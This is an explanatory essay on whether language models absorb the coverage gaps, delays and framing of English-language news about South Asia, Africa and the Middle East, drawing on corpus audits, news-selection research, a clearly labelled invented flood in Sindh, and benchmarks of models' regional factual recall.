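# Do Language Models Inherit the Delays and Framing of English-Language News About South Asia, Africa and the Middle East?

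## What it would mean for a model to inherit the English-language press

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, found in its 2026 survey that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year, largely because of growth in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and in Southern and Eastern Europe.

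What a chatbot can tell those people depends first on its training corpus, the text from which the model learns. English makes up an outsized share of the web text in that corpus. Common Crawl (2024), a nonprofit whose archive of web pages many developers use, acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that English made up 42.08% of one release from late 2025, and Russian, the next most common language, 6.48%. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, estimates that only about 20% of all web pages are in English, though other counts are much higher.

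The English-language press (news in English from anywhere, including Lahore and Lagos) covers some events in South Asia, Africa and the Middle East and skips others. It may pick up a story days after the local papers and frame it differently. A model that learned about those events mostly from English text could inherit the same gaps, delays and framing.

Inheritance is hard to establish because it is a causal claim. It means that if the coverage had been different, the model's answers would have been different too. Poverty, or having too few people online to write anything down, might explain both why a model does badly on Chad and why the press ignores the country.

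### One flood, from the canal to the chatbot

In an invented example, an irrigation canal bursts its bank on the night of June 4 near Kot Sarang, a fictional town in the Pakistani province of Sindh, and 31 people drown. Two Sindhi-language newspapers report the flood the next morning. Residents say a landowner had the bank cut to save his orchard, and both papers name him, list the flooded villages and report demands for a prosecution. On June 6 an English-language daily in Karachi runs a six-paragraph story, with the accusation in the fifth paragraph. Foreign outlets publish nothing until June 9, when protesters block the highway and police shoot two of them. An international news agency then sends out a story about unrest in a flood-hit province, and 150 websites reprint it.

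Later that month, a crawler, which is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, visits the papers' websites. Common Crawl (2026) collected 2.19 billion pages this way in two weeks of April 2026. Crawlers still miss some pages, partly because site owners can tell them to stay out through a file named robots.txt. Anthropic, which develops Claude, states in its technical report on the Claude Fable 5.1 model that its crawler follows those instructions and does not open pages that require a password or sign-in. If the Karachi daily blocks crawlers and one of the Sindhi papers publishes its pages as images, from which the crawler extracts no text, the collected text will consist of one Sindhi report and 150 copies of the agency story.

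The developer then cleans the corpus. Anthropic lists deduplication among its methods, and this would remove most of the 150 copies. That helps a little, but it would leave the rewritten versions, the encyclopedia entry that relies on the agency, and the think-tank note that relies on the encyclopedia.

The next step is pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over the corpus and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next fragment of text a little better. These adjustments make some continuations more likely than others, but they don't store the flood as a record. The model is much more likely to learn a fact well enough to use it if the fact appears many times in varied wordings than if it appears once. The chance is lower still if that one appearance is in Sindhi, a low-resource language, meaning one with little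 text on the web for its number of speakers. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can answer from its parameters, without looking anything up.

A pretrained model continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. To make it one, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This post-training also shapes what the model declines to discuss and how it handles a dispute. Anthropic (2026) describes the aim for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. At this stage, people make choices that are unrelated to news coverage.

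Somebody asks a chatbot in September what happened at Kot Sarang. Without web search, the answer might be that police clashed with protesters after floods in Sindh. The chatbot might also have no answer, or make one up.

With web search, the system retrieves documents for the model to work from before it answers. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes how this differs from ordinary searching. The model can turn the user's question into several searches. It has no index of the web, so it often sends those searches to a conventional search engine. It then selects from the results and combines them into one answer, and the user may never notice where the information came from. If the searches are in English, they return the agency story, even though the landowner's name was online the whole time.

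Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A system makes a source substitution error when it is asked about a local report but answers from an English source that covers the same topic with different details.

### Lag

Lag is the time between an event and when a model's answers reflect it. At Kot Sarang, the agency took five days to report, the crawler arrived a few weeks later, and the developer then took months to finish the model. Those last months affect every country equally. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a release date of September 1, 2026 and a knowledge cutoff (the date its training text ends) of June 2026, so at release the model was more than two months behind on both Bavaria and Sindh. Only the extra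 delay for Sindh could count as inherited.

A five-day delay in news coverage hardly matters for a model released in September, and it matters even less for a flood that happened two years before the training cutoff. This complicates the simple account in which models inherit the delays of the press.

A better mechanism is the time that follow-up text takes to accumulate. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) explains that a corpus holds less about the last months before the cutoff than about equally important earlier events, because other sites have had little time to cite, index and redistribute recent material. If follow-up text accumulates more slowly for Sindh than for Bavaria, the model's knowledge of Sindh will end earlier. Anthropic lists two dates for its models, the end of the training data and the point through which knowledge is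 "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both are in June 2026. But each date covers every subject, and the effective cutoff, the date up to which a model actually knows a given subject, could be quite different for Pakistani canals and American elections.

When a chatbot has search switched on, the five-day delay in coverage becomes the main problem for someone who asks on June 7 about the flood.

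### Framing

The communication scholar Robert Entman, in *Framing* (1993), defined framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable or memorable, in order to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what would fix it. His own example was American foreign news during the Cold War. A civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral fault, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A text need not do all four jobs. In the invented case both versions happen to:

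| | Sindhi newspapers | International agency |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A crime that drowned 31 people | Unrest in a flooded province |
| Cause | A landowner had the bank cut | High water, then anger over slow relief |
| Moral judgment | The landowner is guilty | The police used too much force |
| Remedy | Prosecution | Relief supplies and calm |

Every sentence in the agency story could be true, but the story leaves out the landowner, and Entman held that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. A fact-check therefore won't find an inherited frame. Counting kind and unkind words won't either, because a model could describe Sindh warmly and still leave out the landowner. Entman also complained about researchers who tallied positive and negative messages as if all carried equal weight.

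He also warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on its readers. The same caution ought to apply to models. If the corpus is full of the agency's frame, that is a reason to look for the frame in a model's answers, but it doesn't establish that the frame appears in them.

### English, Western and far away

People who complain that models learn about the world from "Western" news tend to confuse the language of the reporting, the ownership or viewpoint of the outlet, and its distance from the event. Dawn in Pakistan, The Hindu in India, Premium Times in Nigeria and the Daily Nation in Kenya are all local outlets that publish in English. An outlet can also change owners without changing its language or newsroom. The Aga Khan's development fund agreed in March 2026 to sell its controlling stake in the Daily Nation's parent company to a Tanzanian businessman, according to the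 Reuters Institute's *The end of an era at East Africa’s most influential newsroom* (2026). The BBC is a British institution, but its Hindi and Arabic services report in the region's languages and, as Suzgun and colleagues point out, use local journalists who do not merely translate an English feed.

Local English-language papers can be influential abroad even when relatively few people read them at home. In *Watch Your Language*, the Bangladeshi editor Miraj Chowdhury tells Pampalone that the English-language Daily Star dominates how Bangladesh's story is told internationally with a circulation of 50,000, while two of the country's other newspapers each exceed 500,000. A model that relied heavily on the Daily Star would pick up the outlook of English readers in Dhaka, which may well be a bias, but a different one from Washington's.

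Distance also matters when users don't search in English. Kerche and colleagues found that chatbots gave Latin American users searching in their own languages a smaller share of domestic news than search engines did.

Comparing Kenya with Mozambique is one way to test this distinction. If language is what matters, Kenya's large English-language press should help models understand Kenya better than Mozambique, where most newspapers are in Portuguese. Kenyan papers such as the Daily Nation should make little difference if Western attention matters instead.

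### Four claims

The general suspicion contains at least four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Models know less about places that the English-language press covers thinly.
2. They know about events there later.
3. They describe those events in the English-language press's terms.
4. They forecast worse there.

A model that inherited the English-language press's gaps would know less about events that press barely covered. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern consistent with this, in which models accurately recall events prominent in the Global North but omit or invent comparable ones elsewhere. Low scores for poor countries are not enough to establish the claim. A better test would compare events of the same size and date that received different amounts of English-language coverage, such as two equally deadly floods,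 only one of which was reported at length. Better recall of the well-covered flood would support the claim. Equal recall would count against it, as would recall that tracked the total amount of text in all languages, regardless of how much was in English.

A model that knows less about a country does not necessarily learn about it later. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking a model about events from each month of the past two years and plotting the share of correct answers. If the model only knows less about Pakistan than about the United States, Pakistan's line will be lower throughout. If it learns about Pakistan later, Pakistan's line will start to fall sooner, perhaps in January, while the American line holds up until May. Only the earlier fall is evidence of a lag, and parallel lines would count against a lag however far apart they were. The evidence would be stronger if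 the events the model missed were the ones that English-language outlets had been slow to report.

To test whether a model inherits framing, researchers have to identify the frames in the Sindhi reports, the English reports and the model's account, then see which reports the account resembles. An easier design keeps the model and the question the same and changes only the language, as *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) did with statements about the war in Ukraine. If a model's account blames the landowner in Sindhi and reports unrest in English, the model probably does take its framing from its text, but not only from its English text. The strong version of the thesis predicts the agency's story in both languages, so an English account that led with the landowner would be strong evidence against it.

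Raw accuracy is close to useless for judging forecasts, because some countries are harder to predict than others and a forecaster who always answers "no coup next month" will be right nearly everywhere. A fair test measures how much worse the model does than a simple statistical baseline, or than good human forecasters, on the same questions. If that shortfall is no larger in thinly covered countries, the claim fails. If it is larger, the next step is to give the model the local reports it lacked and run the forecasts again. If the extra shortfall then disappears, that is strong evidence that missing news caused it; otherwise, the results suggest another cause.

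### Other explanations for the same patterns

The most mundane rival explanation is that the model understands the language poorly. Anthropic says of Fable 5.1 that "output quality varies by language". A model that wrongly answers a question about Kot Sarang in Sindhi may just be bad at Sindhi. One check is to ask the question in both English and Sindhi and measure the cross-lingual gap, the difference in accuracy between them. Another is to ask in Sindhi about a topic covered across the web, such as the French Revolution. If the model fails there as well, news coverage explains little of its failure on Kot Sarang.

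A model may also inherit a slant from news outside the English-language press. State media are outlets that a government owns, funds or runs, and in some languages they supply much of the available text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports that models answer more favourably to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, although that comparison is correlational. According to Good Authority, a political science site, the researchers asked the same political questions in a country's language and in English. If state media cause the slant, it should be strongest in the local language and favour whoever is in power, whereas the dominance of English-language news gives no reason to expect either pattern.

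Post-training is a more awkward rival explanation, because it would make the corpus largely irrelevant to framing. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared small models before and after post-training and found that preferences between countries mostly appeared afterwards, though they could not rule out earlier preferences that their test had missed. If the same is true of larger models, adding a million Sindhi articles to the corpus might improve a model's knowledge of the flood without changing which country it favors.

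Real differences between countries are another possible explanation. In some places nobody has a reliable death toll, so a model is right to be vague about the number. Some wars surprise everyone, including the people who live there. This explanation may be the hardest to rule out, because coverage partly follows the same differences. Newspapers write more about bigger wars, and they write more easily about countries where officials publish figures and reporters can travel. Matching events by size and date deals with some of this, but it can't do much about a flood whose only death toll came from a local official who may have been biased.

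## How regional news reaches the training data

A model can learn about an event only if editors choose to cover it, other outlets repeat the story, site owners allow crawlers, and a developer keeps the pages. Regional news can be lost at any of these stages.

### What editors pick

Research on how editors choose foreign news goes back to 1965, when Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge examined how four Norwegian newspapers had presented crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Da Silva and Han (2026) write in *Which World Gets Covered?* that researchers have long held that journalists prefer events in countries physically or culturally close to their audience, because those events seem more relevant and cost less to cover. Trade, troops and a shared language also make coverage more likely. Few newspapers gather much foreign news themselves. Most depend on three Western agencies, AFP, AP and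 Reuters, so if none of the three covers a flood in Sindh, most foreign papers won't report it.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) checked whether the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN had covered each of 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The networks had covered about a tenth of them. An African disaster had to kill about 45 times as many people as a European one of the same type to have the same chance of coverage. Asian disasters got more coverage than African ones, but only because Asia had more of the types that make the news, and the difference was not significant after adjusting for type and size.

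The 45-fold figure comes from a model in which each tenfold rise in deaths adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 15 points higher for a European disaster than for an African one with the same death toll, and that each tenfold rise in deaths adds 9 points. The African disaster would then need 10^(15/9), or about 46, times as many deaths to have the same chance of coverage. A fairly modest gap in coverage can therefore produce a huge ratio when extra deaths raise the chance of coverage so little.

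The type of disaster affected coverage even more than its location. By the same method, a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage. Coverage also depended on what else was in the news. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the day a student shot six classmates near Atlanta, and the networks did not cover the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250.

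To study whether news coverage drives American disaster relief, Eisensee and Strömberg needed coverage that varied for reasons unrelated to the disaster, so they used the dates of the Olympic Games. Researchers could use the same method to study language models. If a model recalls disasters from quiet news weeks better than equally deadly ones that struck during the Olympics, coverage probably explains part of the difference, because the Olympics don't affect how many people in Bihar are online.

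American television before 2003 differs greatly from the modern web, but newer evidence also suggests that coverage depends on the type of disaster. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage rose after disasters, and rose more when more people died, but it went mostly to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, with less for floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. The invented flood at Kot Sarang would therefore tend to get less foreign coverage because of its type as well as its location.

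### Articles per conflict event

For wars, the closest thing to a measure of neglect is the attention ratio, which Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, calculated for 22 countries as part of a forecasting test. For a country *c*, it is

$$\text{Attention ratio}(c)=\frac{\text{average monthly conflict articles about } c \text{ in GDELT}}{\text{average monthly conflict events in } c \text{ in ACLED}}$$

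GDELT is an automated index of world news, and ACLED is a hand-coded database of political violence and protest. Over the 74 months from January 2020 to February 2026, GDELT averaged 0.29 articles per ACLED event for Myanmar, 1.02 for South Sudan, 4.21 for Ukraine, 12.12 for Iran and 63.9 for Israel. Nemkova puts the gap between Israel and Myanmar at 224-fold.

I wouldn't be the first to distrust a ratio with a small number on the bottom.

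Belarus has a ratio of 15.34, more than three times Ukraine's, even though ACLED recorded almost no conflict there. Nemkova included Belarus and Poland as controls. Among countries with more than 1,000 events, Nemkova still reports gaps of roughly 15 to 220 times. But the countries named in that comparison, Myanmar and South Sudan on one side and Ukraine, Lebanon and Iran on the other, differ by factors of only about 4 to 42.

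Israel's figure of 63.9 may partly reflect coverage of deaths counted under Palestine. Nemkova counts Israel and Palestine separately, and ACLED places an event where it happened, so a strike on Gaza counts towards Palestine even though many articles about it are also about Israel.

It is also unclear whose attention the ratio measures. Nemkova describes the articles as English-language, but GDELT also processes translated news, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists it as covering more than 100 languages. Nemkova reports querying GDELT through BigQuery, an online database service, but does not specify the table or mention a language filter. If translated stories were included, Israel's ratio counts Hebrew newspapers. Even if they weren't, it counts English-language papers published in Israel, so a high ratio does not by itself show high Western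 attention.

Another weakness of the article count as a guide to training data is that Nemkova counts distinct web addresses. If 150 sites reprint one agency story, they count as 150 articles, but a developer who removes duplicates might keep only one. Gaps in ACLED also raise the ratio, because the database relies partly on news reports and misses events where reporters can't go. Myanmar's true ratio could therefore be lower than 0.29.

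The bottom of the ranking seems more reliable than the top. Seven countries had two or fewer articles per event: Myanmar, the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan, the Central African Republic, Yemen, Somalia and Burkina Faso. A shortage of recorded events can't explain their low ratios, since it would have raised them. Nemkova places all seven in sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, which is wrong about Yemen and hides how widely the ratio varies within the Middle East. Nigeria and Sudan fall in the middle group, and the set includes no South Asian country.

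A country can have a low ratio and still have a lot of text. Ukraine had more articles than any other country in the set, about 1.1 million, but its ratio is middling because ACLED recorded 266,664 events there. The total probably matters more for how well a model can describe the war, and the ratio for whether it has any information about a particular village. The ratio is only an average, so one massacre in Myanmar might have hundreds of articles while thousands of clashes have none.

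### From news sites to the corpus

Some news never becomes text that a crawler could save. In the Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries’ languages alive*, Moïse Mounkoro, who advises a West African fact-checking app, says most conversations in his native Mali take place in WhatsApp voice messages. India's state media are mainly radio and television and have little presence on the web.

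Common Crawl's crawler also skews the data toward English, because it requests English content and a site with several language versions may send back the English one. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated tally of Common Crawl's August 2026 figures, puts English at roughly 42% of pages, Gujarati at 0.0127% and Amharic at 0.0046%. Gujarati has roughly 65 million native speakers and Amharic 35 million. In a crawl of two billion pages, about 92,000 would be in Amharic.

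Popularity may explain part of the shortfall. OBDILCI estimates that Hindi accounts for 3.8% of all web pages but only 0.75% of pages on the million most visited sites. A crawler that prioritises popular sites would therefore collect a smaller share of Hindi pages than the web contains, even if it did not select pages by language.

Developers rarely train on raw crawls. FineWeb is a cleaned and filtered version of Common Crawl's English pages from 2013 to mid-2025, and FineWeb-2 does the same for other languages up to mid-2024. According to page totals from Li and colleagues, a single English crawl from mid-2025 left 197 million pages after cleaning, while FineWeb-2 has about 163 million pages in Arabic, Persian, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu combined, from eleven years of crawls. FineWeb-2 has more pages in Bokmål, the main written form of Norwegian, than in Hindi.

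English news is also duplicated more often in the training data. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on text with duplicates removed across all crawls had performed worse. Li and colleagues measured the effect on news from state media. Keeping one copy of each page cut the English collection from 79 million articles to 21 million, but the collection in other languages only from 39 million to 37 million. Each English article had therefore appeared nearly four times on average. Identical copies probably teach a model less than varied retellings do, but they may still give English reports an advantage unrelated to how many people wrote about an event.

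### Where the publishers are

Counting news pages by the publisher's country would help to distinguish English-language news from Western news, but web addresses can't provide that count. In a 2025 crawl, Common Crawl found that 55% of addresses were on generic domains such as .com, which it cannot assign to a region. Dawn in Pakistan and The Hindu in India both use .com.

Da Silva and Han offer a partial view. They sampled English-language articles from Common Crawl's news archive and kept 324 outlets in 26 countries. Of the 2.76 million places the articles mentioned, 55% were in the outlet's own country. Domestic coverage was heaviest in the United States, followed by Britain, Ireland, India and several other South Asian countries. Foreign coverage was largely about the English-speaking world, continental Europe and parts of Asia.

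A country is therefore much more likely to appear in the corpus if it has a local English-language press. India has one, so a great deal of English text about India comes from Indians. But Sannuta Raghu, who heads the AI lab at the Indian news site Scroll.in, told the Reuters Institute that an English-language newsroom like hers can reach only about 30 million of the country's 1.4 billion people. Da Silva and Han also dropped outlets with fewer than 400 articles in their sample, which removed about a quarter of the articles and probably many small regional papers.

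Li and colleagues matched the web addresses of state media outlets against FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. British outlets supplied 6.35 million of the English pages and Qatari outlets, including Al Jazeera, 3.58 million. South Africa had 3.75 million, Egypt 1.09 million, Nigeria 282,000, Kenya 210,000, Pakistan 185,000, Bangladesh 60,000 and Mozambique 15. These totals leave out most private newspapers and include articles that aren't about politics, such as a South African one about a new album by the Nigerian singer Davido.

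### Publishers that block crawlers

Li and colleagues used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, to classify the outlets as controlled or independent. At controlled outlets, a government controls or has captured the editorial line. Independent outlets, such as the BBC, are publicly funded or managed but make their own editorial decisions. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in mid-2025.

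State media, controlled and independent together, made up only 0.36% of all English pages in the 2013 crawl and 0.19% in the last 2025 crawl. Based on those percentages, controlled outlets supplied roughly 300,000 pages in 2013 and 350,000 in 2025, after a peak of around a million in early 2017. Pages from independent state outlets fell from about 475,000 in 2013 to about 20,000 in 2025.

Much of the independent outlets' decline happened from 2024 onwards. Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers opting out of web crawling, which they infer from the sudden drop in pages. This is plausible because controlled outlets lost far fewer pages over the same period, and governments that want foreigners to read their news have little reason to block crawlers.

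Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, which exaggerates the trend somewhat. State Media Monitor moved the US government's broadcasters, including Voice of America, into the controlled group only in 2025. Those broadcasters account for about 9 million English pages, more than all of Russia's state media. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

For English text as a whole, the effect is probably small. State media made up at most about 0.6% of pages in any crawl. Their share of news pages must be higher, but Li and colleagues did not calculate it. The blocking may matter more for recent events, because older crawls still contain articles that public broadcasters published before they opted out. Blocking also matters less to a developer that licenses news archives directly. The audit does not show whether private papers in Lahore or Lagos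 have blocked crawlers at the same rate.

### Hausa news from abroad

State media take up much more room in some other languages. Li and colleagues' figures for FineWeb-2 include these:

| Language | Total pages | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' part of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Hindi | 22.1 million | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| Urdu | 4.81 million | 1.7% | 55.5% |
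| Swahili | 1.21 million | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Pashto | 640,000 | 5.9% | 31.2% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Amharic | 428,000 | 6.5% | 43.7% |
| Sindhi | 258,000 | under 0.1% | 100% |

Most of the Arabic pages come from state-controlled outlets, and the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Egypt all publish heavily in languages other than English.

State media supply about 40,000 pages in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger. Foreign public broadcasters are the most likely source, though Li and colleagues don't name the outlets. Nearly all the pages come from independent outlets, and the BBC, Germany's Deutsche Welle and France's RFI, which all run Hausa services, count as independent. Nigeria's own state media have only 323 pages in all languages other than English, and Li and colleagues class all of them as controlled. Niger isn't among the countries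 with at least 10,000 pages.

Swahili shows the same pattern. Independent outlets supply about 53,000 Swahili pages, while Kenya and Tanzania together have about 2,500 state-media pages in languages other than English, all from controlled outlets. Independent outlets also supply more than half of the state-media pages in Amharic and about two-thirds of those in Pashto, although all of Ethiopia's and Afghanistan's own state media are controlled.

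A model that learns about northern Nigeria from Hausa text may still be learning partly from editors at broadcasters in London, Bonn or Paris. The reporters are often local, and a broadcaster's Hausa service may choose quite different stories from its English service. But a researcher who treats Hausa text as a purely Nigerian point of view and contrasts it with the English-language press will be comparing sources that overlap.

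The 7% figure could understate the overlap because it is a share of all Hausa pages, including those with no news. The count may also have missed pages from Voice of America's Hausa service, which publishes at its own web address. The sample entry that Li and colleagues print for the broadcaster lists only its main site.

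## What models remember about events in different countries

Without web search, a chatbot can answer only from what it learned in training. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge in *TiEBe*, using events from 22 countries between 2015 and April 2025.

The questions put to the models came from articles, usually news reports, cited on Wikipedia's year pages, which list notable events in a given country and year. The pages listed about 21,000 events, of which about 3,700 were excluded because they cited nothing, the link was dead or the site blocked scrapers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used the remaining articles to write questions in English about the events. It was instructed not to ask about anything that keeps changing, such as a death toll. For the 16 countries where English isn't the main language, it also translated the questions into a local language. This produced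 17,370 questions in English and 6,076 translations, 23,446 in all, across 13 languages. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, and agreed with a human grader on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

The test includes only one South Asian country, India, and only three African countries, Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It includes no Arab countries. Wikipedia's year pages list few events for most African countries, which makes it hardest to add the countries where models might do worst.

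Scores for 12 of the 22 countries were at least 20 points below the score for the United States, and the gap reached 41 points for DR Congo. Part of the gap comes from the dates of the events. More than three-quarters of the questions about DR Congo concern events from 2023 onwards, compared with less than a third of those about the United States, and the nine models' training data ended between 2023 and August 2024. Almeida and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with events from before 2023, which every model could have learned about. Nine countries still trailed the United States by at least 20 points, and the largest gap was 40.

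Only 31 of the English questions were about DR Congo in those earlier years, so chance alone could move one model's score by about 17 points in either direction. The results for the nine countries together are better evidence than the result for DR Congo.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 points across all events but by only 2 points on events from before 2023. Most of its advantage therefore came from its later training cutoff.

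### Place matters more than the language of the question

All those scores come from questions in English, so the models' weak Amharic can't explain them. When the questions were translated into the local language, the models' average accuracy stayed within 3 points of their accuracy in English for 10 of the 16 countries. The big exceptions were Amharic in Ethiopia and Tok Pisin in Papua New Guinea, where every model did much worse. An Ethiopian who asks in Amharic gets worse answers both because the model learned little about Ethiopia and because it handles Amharic badly. The test used French as the local language for DR Congo, so it didn't measure how well models do in Lingala.

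Models show the same divide between places when asked for official statistics. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models released in 2023 for eleven World Bank figures, such as population and maternal mortality, on each of about 200 countries. The average error was about 1.5 times as large for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America, and the 15 countries with the smallest errors were all rich.

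The divide remained three years later. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, 100 questions about population and health. Each question was asked about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. In English, the models averaged about 50% on the two rich countries and 20% on Nigeria. Switching from English to Yoruba, the hardest of the four Nigerian languages, lowered scores by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on Britain and the United States.

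The best models generally do only slightly worse in languages other than English. GPT-5.6 scored 28% on Nigeria in English, 31% in Igbo and 22% in Yoruba. But that 31% was the highest score any of the eight models got on Nigeria in any language, while the three best models scored 66% to 79% on Britain and the United States.

Eighty-one of the 100 answers to the Nigerian questions come from a single 2024 health survey, whose final report appeared in 2025, so some models may have had little chance to learn them. Afolabi and colleagues argue that recency doesn't explain the poor results, because the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, but that comparison is based on only three questions.

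The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries. It answered 98% of the questions on politics correctly, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics. The politics and culture questions covered well-known facts such as leaders, capitals and landmarks. Accuracy on news events probably falls somewhere in between, higher for a coup, which is closer to a well-known fact like the president's name, and lower for the flood at Kot Sarang, which is closer to a statistic like the fertility rate.

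For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, largely from school, professional and licensing exams, and used GPT-5.5 to translate them into English. On questions about a particular region, the strongest models they tested (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all scored higher in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did better in English. Poor translations could explain part of the strongest models' result. If they don't explain all of it, those models didn't learn about the world only through English, but also learned a good deal from text in the regions' own languages.

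Even so, the same four models scored about 14 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on regional facts that English reference works also cover. On 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest shares of questions at this level.

In *ListQA* (2026), a test of recalling lists of facts from Wikipedia, every family of models also scored lowest on Africa and Asia. The models did as well on South America as on Europe and North America, which is hard to explain by English alone, although the South American sample was small.

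None of these tests covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and TiEBe's results on events stop at models from April 2025.

### How often a fact has to appear

OLMo's developers published its training corpus and copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can check how much Nigerian text went into it, which they can't do for GPT-5.6. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters to study how a fact's frequency affects recall.

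One study tested a model on 1,197 simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in 12 languages including Arabic and Turkish. For each fact, it counted the training documents that contained both names. The chance of a right answer rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of that count (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect line), so going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. By that logic, a few dozen more reports about Kot Sarang could improve a model's recall more than thousands more about London.

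The pattern also held within individual languages. The model did recall some facts that were rare in a language, and Liu and colleagues attributed most of these to transfer from English, where they were common. Transfer worked mainly for questions with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, and for names that look alike in both languages. It would do little to help a model recall the landowner at Kot Sarang, whom most of the English reports don't mention.

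Frequency is a weaker guide to any single fact. Liu and colleagues found that the cutoff that best separated recalled facts from missed ones in English was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every one would have done nearly as well. Liu and colleagues also didn't alter the corpus to see what changed, so common facts may be easier to recall for some other reason. The facts they tested were also about capitals and continents, not news events.

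Afolabi and colleagues doubt that online prominence explains the Nigerian deficit, because the models scored the same on Britain as on the United States, which has a far larger presence online. But if accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text about a country, two countries with a great deal of text could score about the same while a country with a hundredth as much scores much lower. Afolabi and colleagues think the deficit arises because Nigerian statistics are in PDF tables, while training corpora consist mostly of prose. This is compatible with the frequency account, since a number that nobody repeats in prose will rarely appear in the corpora.

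### Locked in one language, or only noisier

Models sometimes answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and researchers disagree about why. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* that models store facts separately by language. Their benchmark has about 800 recall questions in 13 languages, such as which country Mumbai is in. Llama-3-70B got 2.4% wrong when the question was in the language of the country concerned, and 9.9% wrong otherwise. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, the figures were 4.6% and 25.8%. Several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English.

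A flaw in this design is that the right answer is always a country, so a model that guessed Saudi Arabia for every question in Arabic would appear to have stored its facts about Saudi Arabia in Arabic.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that the fact is usually available in both languages and the answers are just noisier in one of them. They give each possible answer *k* a score *z*, and the chance that the model produces it is

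$$P(k)=\frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

where α sets how sharply the model favours its top answer. Suppose three candidate years have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. With α at 6, the model gives the top year 95% of the time. With α at 1, it gives that year only 51% of the time. On the noise account, changing the language lowers α but leaves the ranking alone. If models store facts by language, the ranking itself changes and a different year comes out on top.

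Repeating the question can therefore help distinguish between the two accounts. If the answers are noisy, asking ten times and taking the most common answer should bring the two languages into agreement. If the model ranks the possible answers differently in each language, the disagreement will remain and the wrong answer will become more consistent.

Piratla and colleagues tested this on five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. The answers in different languages became more similar as the number of attempts rose, and after ten attempts they were effectively indistinguishable for about 90% of the questions. The gap also nearly disappeared wherever a model answered consistently in the original language, as we would expect if noise causes the gap.

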